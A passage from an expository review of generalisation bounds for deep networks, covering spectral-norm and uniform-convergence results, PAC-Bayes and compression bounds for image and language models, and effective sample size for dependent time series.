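The first bracket is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which also appears in the Observer's bound. It can grow exponentially with depth. For ten layers, the product is 1,024 if each layer has a spectral norm of 2, compared with 1 if each has a norm of 1.

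The number b for a layer measures how far its weights are from a reference matrix fixed in advance. It is the sum, over the layer's units, of the length of the vector of differences in each unit's incoming weights. A layer that copies 1,000 numbers has a spectral norm of 1, but its b is 1,000 if the reference is zero. So b can grow with the width, even though the width appears explicitly in the bound only inside a logarithm. If the reference is the copying matrix itself, b is 0, and Bartlett and colleagues recommend this choice for residual networks, whose layers add to a copy of their input.

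The proof differs from Lin and Zhang's mainly in how it covers a single layer. Bartlett and colleagues approximate a layer by an average of k matrices, each with one non-zero entry. Drawing these at random gives an error of about b‖X‖/√k, so k = (b‖X‖/ε)² matrices are enough for an error of ε. A layer with d inputs and m outputs has about 2dm such matrices, so there are at most (2dm)^k averages. The logarithm of that is k ln(2dm), so the number of weights appears only inside a logarithm, whereas it was a multiplier in Lin and Zhang's count.

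The margin is in the bound because the scores have no natural scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every score ten times larger without changing any prediction. R and the margins also grow tenfold, so R/γ stays the same if γ is scaled up with them. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, points out that a bound with the margin but without the norms would be invalid, since anyone could shrink it by scaling up the weights. A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more of the training examples as errors. A forecaster of taxi counts has no margin, so the steepness of the loss takes the place of 1/γ in its bound.

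Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels. The product of spectral norms was larger for the random labels and rose along with the generalisation gap during training. It kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed that growth. They then divided each training example's margin by R‖X‖/n, which puts different networks on one scale. These normalised margins were smaller for random labels than for real ones, and much larger for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is easy to classify. The spectral bound therefore reflects differences in labels and data that the class-based bounds miss. This evidence concerns only rankings, because they compared distributions of margins and did not turn the bound into an error rate.

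### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound that explains generalisation should also shrink as the training set grows, at about the same rate as the error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST. They trained fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer on training sets of different sizes n. To make the runs comparable, they trained each network until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

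The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). The product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance between the trained weights and their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Both quantities are in the numerators of the bounds, and together they grew faster than the √n in the denominators. The spectral bound and a closely related one grew like n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the test error to 37% of its old value and make the bounds nearly five times larger.

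How the bounds scale with n depends on the training settings. The networks above updated their weights after every example. With updates after every 32 examples, the bounds fell like n^(−0.23), more slowly than the test error, which fell like n^(−0.44). For a network with one very wide hidden layer, the bounds were almost flat. Raising γ to the median margin did not stop the growth, and it makes the training term alone 0.5. At a fixed n, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by a factor of around a hundred.

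Nagarajan and Kolter also tried replacing the distance from the starting weights with the size of the region that training reaches from one starting point. Two networks trained from the same start on independent training sets ended up further apart as n grew, so the change did not help either. The older bounds based on counting weights do at least shrink like 1/√n.

### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

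Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some cases no other measure of weight size can behave better in a bound based on uniform convergence.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has a short signal part and a long noise part. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise has D random Gaussian entries, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step. The resulting weights are 2nu for the signal and, for the noise, the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

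The classifier is right when its output times y is positive. The signal always contributes 2nu · 2u, which is 4. What the noise contributes depends on whether the classifier has seen the example:

- For a new example, the noise is unrelated to the noise vectors in the weights. Its contribution is random, with a typical size of 32 √(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, that is about 1, and the total falls below zero only about once in 25,000 examples.
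- For a training example, its own noise vector is one of the terms in the weights, so the noise adds about 32 and the total is about 36.
- For a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the noise subtracts 32 and the total is about −28.

So the classifier has no training error and almost no true error, but it misclassifies every example in a copy of its training set with the noise reversed. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, that copy is as likely a training set as the original.

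Uniform convergence requires a single bound on the difference between true and training error that holds for every classifier in the class and every training set, except for a few sets with total probability δ. Nagarajan and Kolter use the smallest possible class, which contains only the classifiers that training produces on the remaining sets, all with a true error below some small ε. The excluded sets must be the same for all classifiers, but each classifier gets every point wrong in the reversed copy of its own training set, and these copies are together too probable to exclude. For δ up to 1/4, some training set S and its reversed copy both remain. The classifier trained on S has a true error below ε and an error of 1 on the copy, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε.

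In the same example, a standard bound divides the length of the weight vector by √n. That length grows like √n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows. Nagarajan and Kolter had measured this pattern on MNIST.

### Two spheres

A linear model with a hand-made noise part is very different from a deep network, so they looked for the same effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. The task has 1,000 input dimensions and two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on between about 4,000 and 65,000 points.

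The test error fell as 1/√n. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point radially onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network classified 0% of these points correctly, even with about 60,000 of them, although it had not been trained to get them wrong.

This can happen because, in 1,000 dimensions, two random points on these spheres are nearly always about 1.4 or 1.5 apart, while a moved point is only 0.1 from the training point it came from. The network's boundary bulges around each training point far enough to enclose the moved copy, but new points almost never land in a bulge. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities, which make uniform convergence fail but hardly affect the true error.

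The moved set has the same distribution as a real training set, so the rest of the argument works as in the linear case. However, the misclassification is an observation about trained networks, and it depends on the set-up. With an outer radius of 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified the moved points perfectly, so the argument did not apply. The effect also weakens if there are too many training points for the size of the network.

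### What the theorem covers

The result concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the true error can be from the training error in either direction. The only large gap in the linear example is harmless, because the training error on the reversed copy is far above the true error and a guarantee only needs to exclude the opposite case. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their theorem would not apply to a bound that is one-sided throughout. A one-sided version of their tightest bound would be tiny here, because no classifier in the class has a true error above ε. But that explanation is circular, since it requires knowing beforehand that all those true errors are small.

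The theorem applies to most bounds in use, because the tools used to prove them work in both directions even when the final bound covers only one. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, gives the same margin above and below. The theorem also extends to bounds that give each network its own value, such as one proportional to the length of its weight vector.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which grow with a trained model's distance from a prior fixed before seeing the data, are a less clear-cut case because they are usually stated as one-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the two standard ways of adapting them to a single fixed network both give bounds that are in effect two-sided. For one of these methods, they prove that the bound in the linear example cannot go below about 0.22. They call such guarantees nearly vacuous, which seems too strong, since 0.22 is poor for a classifier that almost never errs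 but still well below the 0.5 of guessing.

The theorem does not cover networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. It also does not affect the test-set bound, which applies to a single network that has already been trained. A good bound may still be possible for a modified network. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with very few weights and a small, valid bound, but the theorem rules out using uniform convergence to extend that bound to the original classifier.

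### How large the bounds are

Bazinet and colleagues computed a norm-based bound by Galanti and others (2023) for two networks of ordinary quality. The first, trained on MNIST, has a test error of 0.50%, and the bound on its error rate is about 3 × 10⁸ %. The second, a residual network, has a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10 and a bound of about 4 × 10²¹ %. If the MNIST bound shrank at the usual rate of 1/√n and the weights stopped growing, bringing it down to 100% would take about 10¹³ times as much data.

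Bazinet and colleagues attribute the large values of norm-based bounds to the loss used in training. Classifiers normally minimise cross-entropy, which keeps falling as margins grow, even after every training example is classified correctly, so the weights keep growing. They also cite evidence that norm-based bounds sometimes rank networks in the wrong order, so the bounds would be a poor guide for choosing an architecture. On the same two networks, bounds that use a compressed or otherwise simpler surrogate model are below 100%.

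### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (Huang, Sun and Wu, 2026) proves a uniform convergence bound for residual networks that shrinks like 1/√n. Its leading term does not depend on the number of layers, so the bound also covers the limit of infinitely many layers, where the network becomes a differential equation. The bound applies to all networks whose weights stay below a fixed size, so the problem that Zhang and colleagues raised remains. If the size limit allows some network in the class to fit random labels, the bound has to be large for real labels too.

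A second line of work considers only the part of the class that the weights pass through during training. It bounds the largest gap at any point on this path, using a measure of the path's complexity. One such measure is the fractal dimension, which describes how quickly the number of balls needed to cover the path grows as the balls shrink. Earlier bounds of this kind also contained a term for how much information the path carries about the training data, which nobody could compute for a real network. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) replaces this term with a stability assumption, roughly that changing one training example does not change the result of training much. This gives the first fully computable topological bounds, which are based on the shape of the path, for optimisers used in practice.

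The guarantee then depends on the stability assumption. Zhang and colleagues had already examined uniform stability, the strictest form, and concluded that networks trained over many passes through the data do not have it. They also objected that it ignores the labels, so it could not distinguish a network that generalises from one that memorised noise. A weaker form might do better, but it has to be verified for the particular network.

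Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give every trained network its own complexity. They start from something like the bound with a prior, in which the penalty grows as a model's share of the prior shrinks. Among infinitely many networks with real-valued weights, a single network's share is usually zero, so its penalty would be infinite. Li and Xu instead use the share of all networks within a distance ε of the trained one, and add ε to the bound. The penalty is therefore small for a network in a large neighbourhood of similar networks.

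For a fully connected network they work out what this costs. Leaving out constants, logarithms and some conditions,

true error − training error ≲ sqrt( (1/n) × sum over layers of (width in + width out) × d_eff ),

where d_eff is the number of directions that the layer's inputs really use across the data. One of their MNIST networks has layers with 4,096 units, but near its output the data use only about 12 directions. Such a layer counts for about 98,000 in the sum, although it has 16.8 million weights.

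Li and Xu call the sum, in its exact form, the Riemannian dimension, and they compare it with older measures on networks of increasing size:

| Measure on MNIST | Smallest to largest value |
|---|---|
| Spectral complexity of Bartlett and colleagues | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| VC dimension (grows with the number of weights) | 9 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Riemannian dimension | 4.8 × 10⁷ to 6.4 × 10⁷ |

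The new measure is far smaller, and it falls as the networks get wider, while the VC dimension rises. But these are complexities, and getting an error rate from them requires dividing by n and taking the square root. The resulting bounds are all vacuous. With 60,000 training images, the Riemannian dimension gives between 28 and 33, before any constants, against a measured gap of about 0.02. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives between 7 and 14, against a measured gap of 0.06 to 0.08.

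The Riemannian dimension has mixed support as a way of ranking networks. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 8.8 million for a network with 20 layers to 2.6 million for one with 110 layers, and the measured gap falls from 0.075 to 0.058. On MNIST, it also falls steadily, but the gap varies between 0.016 and 0.022 with no clear trend.

It is also unclear whether the bound can be computed. The version that Li and Xu prove without extra conditions depends on the network's features on both the training data and the unknown distribution the data come from. To use the training data alone, they need a further condition, roughly that the directions that matter in the training data also account for nearly everything that matters in new data. They leave open the problem of showing when this holds. Their experiments use this second version and replace a quantity that is hard to compute with the product of spectral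 norms. They warn that this substitution is not enough by itself to meet the theorem's conditions.

For design, they do suggest adding the complexity to the training loss to steer the optimiser towards networks where it is low. Their measurements show that ordinary training already reduces this complexity after a short initial phase.

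## Bounds built on compression, from MNIST to billion-parameter language models

The bound with a prior, the alternative to measuring weights, gave the traffic network a margin of 13.6 when the network's description listed all million weights at 32 bits each. Since 2017, theorists have looked for much shorter descriptions of networks that still predict well, and this work has produced most of the informative bounds for deep networks.

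### What memorising costs in bits

Suppose a network fits 50,000 images with random labels from ten classes, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the full list takes about 166,000 bits. Anyone who has the images can recover the list by running the network, so except by a rare fluke, no code fixed in advance can describe the network in many fewer than 166,000 bits. The margin, sqrt(b ln 2 / (2n)), is therefore about 1.07 or more, and the bound is vacuous.

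A network that fits into 2,000 bits can memorise only about 600 random MNIST labels. With high probability, its test error exceeds its training error by at most about 0.12, so if it classifies nearly all 50,000 training images correctly, it must have found a real pattern.

Wilson explains that to compute such a bound, one trains the network by any method, measures its training error, saves the network to a file, and puts the file size into the formula. Because no file may be the beginning of another, a file of b bits needs about 2 log₂ b extra bits, or 22 for a file of 2,000 bits.

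### Describing a cloud of networks

Many weights can change a little without affecting the predictions, so recording all their digits wastes bits. PAC-Bayes bounds exploit this by describing a whole cloud of similar networks instead of one. Let P be a probability distribution over networks, fixed before anyone sees the data (the prior), and let Q be another, chosen after training. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

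average true error over Q ≤ average training error over Q + sqrt( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on networks that are unlikely under P.

For a single weight, let P be a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread of 1, and suppose training sets the weight to 0.5. If the weight can change by only about 0.001 without spoiling the predictions, Q has to be a bell curve around 0.5 with that spread, and the divergence is 6.5 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) If the weight can change by about 0.5, the divergence is 0.44 nats. A weight that can keep the spread of 1 around 0 adds nothing, so a network with millions of weights can have a small total divergence.

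If Q puts all its probability on one network h from a countable list, KL(Q‖P) becomes ln(1/P(h)), and the result is essentially the earlier bound with a prior. If Q is spread over many networks, the guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn at random from Q and doesn't directly apply to any one fixed network.

The choice of prior can matter as much as the data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) bounds the error of prompts that ask a language model whether online comments contain hate speech. The prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the wording of the prompt. "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a negative log probability of 39.6 nats with no context, and 26.9 nats if the model is first given a sentence about the task. With 160 examples, this lowers the bound on the error rate from 82% to 64%, mostly because the wording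 is more probable. Both bounds are still above the 50% error rate of random guessing.

### From MNIST to ImageNet

Generalisation bounds based on the number of weights become vacuous even for small networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that 72 units in the first layer of an MNIST network are enough. Each image has 784 pixels, so those units have about 56,000 weights, nearly as many as there are training images.

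Dziugaite and Roy searched for the distribution Q over weights that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples, including networks with millions of weights. Wilson notes that their bound is informative for real MNIST labels and vacuous for random ones, a distinction that bounds based on the class of networks failed to make.

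Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used ordinary network-compression software to get non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. They called these bounds "far from tight" and worked out that a good one would require a network with 10% training error and 30% test error, compressed to 30 kibibytes. The square-root formula would add a margin of 26 points to that network's training error, giving a bound of 36%. Their own compressed network was about ten times that size, for which the same formula gives a margin of 82 points.

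The next improvement came from compressing during training. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) trains only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random rule spreads over all the weights. It rounds these numbers coarsely and stores them compactly. The random rule is part of the code, so it adds nothing to the description. For a network with millions of weights, the paper bounds the error on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Even with no training mistakes, a bound this low would require a description of at most about 1.5 kilobytes.

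### Why text needs a different inequality

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, about 11 nats.

Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the simplest way to get independent examples is to treat each document as one, but this leaves too few examples. Modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 Lotfi and others obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, at the document level, but they had to compress the models by a factor of more than 100, which ruined their performance.

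Counting tokens instead requires a proof that does not assume independence. Hoeffding's inequality uses independence to split the mean of e^(λD) into one factor per example. For text, the shortfall at each position is the expected loss on the next token, given everything before it, minus the actual loss. Given the earlier text, the shortfall averages zero, so the average of the last token's factor is at most a fixed number, whatever that text was. This number can be taken outside the mean, and the same step then works for each earlier token in turn, back to the beginning. A running total whose next change averages zero, given everything so far, is called a martingale, such as a gambler's winnings in a series of fair games. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to martingales.

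Lotfi and others used Azuma's inequality in a second paper from 2024. Finzi and colleagues replaced it with a sharper one that takes into account how much the loss varies. Let C be the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, apart from a negligible addition. Azuma's inequality gives a margin of about Δ sqrt(C/2), where Δ is the largest possible loss, and the new inequality gives

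ΔC + Σ√C,

where Σ measures how far the losses typically stray from what the model itself expects. For C = 1/9 and Δ = 11, Azuma's margin is 2.6 nats, while the leading term of the new one is 1.2.

A language model's loss has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. Finzi and colleagues therefore mix in a small uniform probability, replacing p with (1 − α)p + α/V, where V is the number of possible tokens. The loss then cannot exceed ln(V/α).

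### The 1.8-nat example

These pieces give the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss of the smoothed, quantised model ≤ training loss of the original + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

Quantising means rounding each weight to b bits, and the quantisation gap is the resulting increase in training loss. C is then (N/D) × b × ln 2, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Finzi and colleagues assume about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing, according to the "Chinchilla" research on scaling language models.

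They work through a typical case with V = 50,000 and b = 3, so that C is about 1/9:

| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.22 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Loss variation, Σ√C | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8, against 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to an average choice among about 7 equally likely tokens, 3.8 nats to about 45, and random guessing to 50,000. The bound is informative, but a model much worse than the real one would also satisfy it. Some of the excess comes from rounding up in the proof. With the best α, about 0.1, the smoothing adds 0.36 nats instead of 0.47.

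The theorem applies to the smoothed and quantised model and to a particular kind of loss. It bounds how badly the model would predict if each next token were drawn afresh for the same contexts as in the training text. Finzi and colleagues find it plausible that the model would also predict well in contexts it has never seen, but they do not prove it.

### Does the bound improve with scale?

Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and public training data. They quantised the weights to 4 bits and left out the largest model because it did not quantise properly. The bound falls as the models grow, roughly in step with the training loss.

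Most of the margin, however, stays the same. At a fixed number of tokens per weight and bits per weight, C is constant, and so are the two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C). At 4 bits they come to about 2.0 nats for a model of any size. The loss variation Σ does shrink. It falls from about 0.75 at 70 million weights to 0.31 at 7 billion on the curve that Finzi and colleagues fitted, which lowers the bound by roughly 0.16 nats. The quantisation gap shrinks as well. The proved improvement in the margin is therefore small, and the rest of the improvement in the bound comes from the lower training loss.

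To argue that C itself falls, they estimate how much information a model takes from its data. In a thought experiment, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the first token using a code based on the model's predictions, and both then train on it, which keeps their models identical. They repeat this until the receiver has the whole dataset and the trained model. The message length is the sum of the losses along the way. Subtracting the length of the data as coded by the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model. This estimate equals the area between the loss curve and its final level.

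For the Pythia models, this estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Bits per weight therefore fall with size, and if the estimate is right, the whole margin shrinks towards zero. But the estimate gives looser bounds than plain quantisation until models reach about 20 billion weights. It also isn't a proof, because the subtraction requires a lower limit on the data's code length given the model, and the final loss provides only an upper limit. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Despite the "provably" in their title, only the small terms are proven, and the result for the large ones is a well-supported guess.

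### Fine-tuning with checkable rewards

A short description is easier to find if most of the model existed beforehand. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies a common last stage of training, in which a pretrained model writes answers, a program checks them, and training favours answers that pass. The paper treats the pretrained model as part of the coding scheme, so only the update has to be described.

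The answers add a second source of chance, because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A standard device, the Gumbel-max trick, draws all the random numbers beforehand from a distribution that does not depend on the model. The model adds one of them to its score for each candidate token and takes the highest total, which gives exactly the right probabilities. The answer is now a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the update, so the usual argument applies to questions and random numbers alike. With m training questions, k sampled answers to each and an update of b bits, the true success rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

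measured success rate − (1 + 1/√k) × sqrt( (b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The bound depends on the final update, not on the training method that produced it. So Zhu and colleagues train a "teacher" with a large update, then train a "student" with a tiny one to imitate it token by token. The student's update uses 16 free parameters for a weight matrix, each rounded to one of five levels. On average, it is 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy drops by 15% on average.

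They tested a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million questions in each. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. It exceeds the pretrained model's measured accuracy by 9–51%, which shows that the training taught something that carries over to new questions. In three of the four subjects, the penalty for the size of the update is 7 to 8 points, which by the formula corresponds to an update of roughly one kilobyte.

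The guarantee requires that new questions come from the same source as the training questions and that the pretrained model did not depend on the training questions. Public datasets may violate the second requirement. For example, the general-knowledge set includes MMLU, an exam-style test from 2021 that may well have been in the pretraining data.

### Certifying the original network through a simpler one

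All these bounds cover a compressed or randomised model. Bazinet and colleagues extend them to the network that somebody actually uses. Call that network f and a simpler stand-in, or surrogate, h. Whenever f is wrong and h is right, the two must give different answers. Therefore

true error of f ≤ true error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Any of the methods above can bound the error of h. Measuring the disagreement between f and h takes only fresh unlabelled examples, which are easier to get than labelled ones, and the test-set bound turns the measured rate into a guarantee. It doesn't matter how f was designed or trained.

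Their results, with 99% confidence, vary a lot with the choice of surrogate:

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random part of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn (trained on a chosen subset) | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes cloud of networks | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Measured test error of the original | 0.50% | 5.84% |

Pick-To-Learn uses a variant of compression in which a model that depends on only a few training examples is described by naming them. The surrogate with the best result doesn't need even this description, because its training examples are chosen at random and the remaining ones serve as an ordinary test set. Its guarantee is a test-set bound plus a disagreement term.

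The compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates are more similar to this than they look, because in both cases the bound mostly measures how well a network trained on some of the data does on the rest. Bazinet and colleagues first trained these networks on 20% to 70% of the data and used the result as the prior. On CIFAR-10 the compressed update then takes about 30 bytes, and they report that it improves the network only marginally, "if at all". The PAC-Bayes posterior is only 1.6 nats from its prior.

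### The dispute over a bound without surrogates

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, bound the error of the trained network itself, not a surrogate. They divide the possible inputs into regions, typically 200, and count the training examples in each. The bound is the training error plus a term they compute from those counts.

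Bazinet and colleagues class this bound as vacuous. They object that the original version drew the regions by clustering the training data, although the theorem requires regions chosen independently of that data. With random regions, they found the bound vacuous on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With regions drawn from separate images, it was 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, while guessing gives an error of about 90%.

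The revised paper accepts the condition and reports results for ImageNet. For 30 networks with test errors of 12–30%, the bounds are 40–56% with random regions and 30–46% with regions based on the separate ImageNet validation set. These results do not contradict those of Bazinet and colleagues, because ImageNet has more than 20 times as many training images as either of the other datasets.

A more serious problem is that, with random regions, the bound exceeds the training error by 36.65 points for all 30 networks, because this margin depends only on how many images fall into each region. The margin would be the same for the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels, which had a training error of 4.8%. Than and Phan's bound on that network's error rate would therefore be about 41%, but its true error on randomly labelled images is 99.9%.

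The theorem assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss. The randomly labelled images satisfy both assumptions, so the theorem cannot be right as stated. The error is probably in a step of the proof that treats the trained network as fixed, although it was fitted to the same examples, and then averages over all the networks that training might have produced. Until someone repairs the proof, the ImageNet figures are not guarantees.

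Even for ranking networks, the version with random regions gives no information beyond the training error. It ranks a vision transformer with a test error of 20.3% above a network with a test error of 11.8%, because the transformer's training error is lower.

### What a training-set bound adds to a test set

Test-set bounds are tighter in nearly every case. To save computing, Zhu and colleagues measure the student's success on only 4,096 of the training questions, and this sampling alone adds 2.2 points to the margin at 95% confidence. The penalty for the size of the update widens it further. If they had set aside 4,096 questions before training, the entire margin would have been 1.9 points. That would have used less than 1% of the questions, and the bound would also have applied to the more accurate teacher, without compression. Their extension to new kinds of question uses labelled examples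 held out of training, so its formula has no compression term.

The same holds for the surrogate method. Its disagreement sets contain roughly 10,000 images, all with labels. Using those labels to test the original networks directly would give bounds of about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.4% on CIFAR-10, instead of 1.79% and 17.36%. The surrogate method makes sense when fresh unlabelled examples are easy to get but labels for them are not.

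One argument for training-set bounds is that they leave all the labelled data for training. This matters most when data are scarce, which is also when the bounds are weakest. With 160 examples, the best bound Madras and colleagues report is 46.8%, for an instruction with a test error of 11.2%. Testing on 80 fresh examples and finding the same error rate would give a bound of about 23% at the same 90% confidence.

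Training-set bounds also stay valid however many models somebody tries, but a test set achieves the same with a slightly wider margin.

Most of these bounds have to be justified by the insight they offer, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) argue this openly in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. They freeze a language model, use a second network to break its internal activity into separate features, and bound the loss by the number of features that appear in held-out text. The bound needs about 50,000 text samples to beat random guessing. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, but object that it offers "no structural insight". With 50,000 samples, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality would be about half a percent of the range of the loss.

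### Do compression bounds explain generalisation?

Wilson, a co-author of the papers by Lotfi and colleagues and by Finzi and colleagues, argues that they do. Zhang and colleagues had presented it as a puzzle that networks able to fit random labels still generalise, but Wilson thinks no new theory is needed to explain this. A model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still prefer simple solutions, using its flexibility only when simpler solutions don't fit the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on what the model can represent.

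His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that rises steeply for the higher powers. When fitted to points on a smooth curve, it uses mainly the low powers and predicts well between the points, but when fitted to pure noise, it still passes through every point. Rademacher complexity cannot distinguish the two cases, but a compression bound can, because only the smooth solution has a short description.

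Wilson adds that larger networks often compress to smaller files than small networks trained on the same task, so compression bounds can tighten as networks grow. This matches the tendency of larger networks to generalise better in practice, whereas bounds based on the number of weights loosen as networks grow.

The main objection to these bounds is that they describe a compressed version of the network rather than the network itself. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures for deep learning, raises this objection to the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. A modern network usually has almost no training error, but its compressed version may have a lot. *Position* argues that a bound that is tight despite a large training error mainly measures the quality of the compression method. It also reports that the KL term stays almost constant as the training set grows, although a good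 measure of complexity should respond to the amount of data. The critique does not reject all PAC-Bayes bounds, since one based on the probability that the prior gives to the training labels was tight and ranked three datasets correctly by difficulty.

In experiments by Bazinet and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate has a test error of 14.95%, against 5.84% for the original, and the disagreement term adds 15 points to the bound. Explaining why the surrogate generalises therefore doesn't account for most of the original's advantage. Mild compression does far less damage. When they rounded the weights of two language models to 4 bits each, on a task of classifying product reviews, they could guarantee that the error changed by only about 2 points. But the rounded models were still too large for a non-vacuous bound of their own.

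Wilson suggests that training finds compressible networks because, as networks grow, solutions that tolerate changes in their weights come to fill far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that overfit. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data, and these networks generalised competitively with trained ones. Finzi and colleagues leave open why training finds compressible language models, because their information estimate depends on the shape of the training curve, which they do not explain.

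## Networks trained on a single dependent time series

Most of the bounds so far assume independent examples. The martingale argument for language models avoids this assumption but covers only the contexts in the training text. A traffic forecaster usually learns from one city's history, in which each hour depends on the hours before it. To prove a guarantee for new hours, researchers must first work out how much information that history contains.

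### What 18,000 correlated points are worth

Suppose each value in a series is 0.8 times the previous value plus fresh random noise, which makes it a first-order autoregressive series. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8, values two steps apart 0.64, and values k steps apart 0.8^k.

If N values with variance σ² were independent, their average would have variance σ²/N. Here every pair of values adds something too, and the total is

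variance of the average ≈ (σ²/N) × (1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …)) = 9σ²/N.

The average of 18,000 such values is therefore as uncertain as the average of 2,000 independent ones, so the effective sample size is 2,000. For N values with lag-one correlation ρ, the effective sample size is N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

Sampling the same period more often barely increases the effective sample size. Doubling the sampling rate would give 36,000 values, but neighbouring values would have a correlation of about 0.894, and the effective sample size would be 2,006. At ten times the original rate, it would be 2,008. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting*, argue from a similar calculation that no architecture can overcome this limit. They give the error as O(1/√T), where T is the time span, but this is an upper bound, so the error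 could still fall faster.

Denser measurements do help in estimating some quantities. Gloter and Yoshida (2026), in *Risk comparison theorems and application to deep learning of diffusion coefficients*, study networks that learn how strongly a process fluctuates from moment to moment. Short-term movements carry most of the information about these fluctuations, so the paper's bound improves with the number of observations, provided the time span also grows fast enough.

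Even for the autoregressive series, the effective sample size of 2,000 applies only to estimating the average. If the noise is Gaussian, the squared values have a correlation of 0.64^k at lag k, so 18,000 of them are equivalent to about 4,000 independent ones. The best possible forecaster predicts 0.8 times the last value. Its errors are independent noise terms, so 18,000 points give 18,000 independent measurements of its loss. The effective sample size therefore depends on the quantity being estimated, which matters for the experiments below.

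### Mixing and blocking

A bound on a network's error needs a condition on the whole series, not just on its correlations. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, use β-mixing. Take the history up to now and any event at least k steps ahead, such as a jam at eight tomorrow. Knowing the history changes the probability of that event by some amount. The coefficient β(k) is the largest such change over all events, averaged over possible histories. The series is mixing if β(k) goes to zero as k grows. It is exponentially mixing if

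β(k) ≤ C₀ e^(−ck)

for some constants C₀ and c. In the autoregressive series with Gaussian noise, β(k) shrinks like 0.8^k, so c is 0.223.

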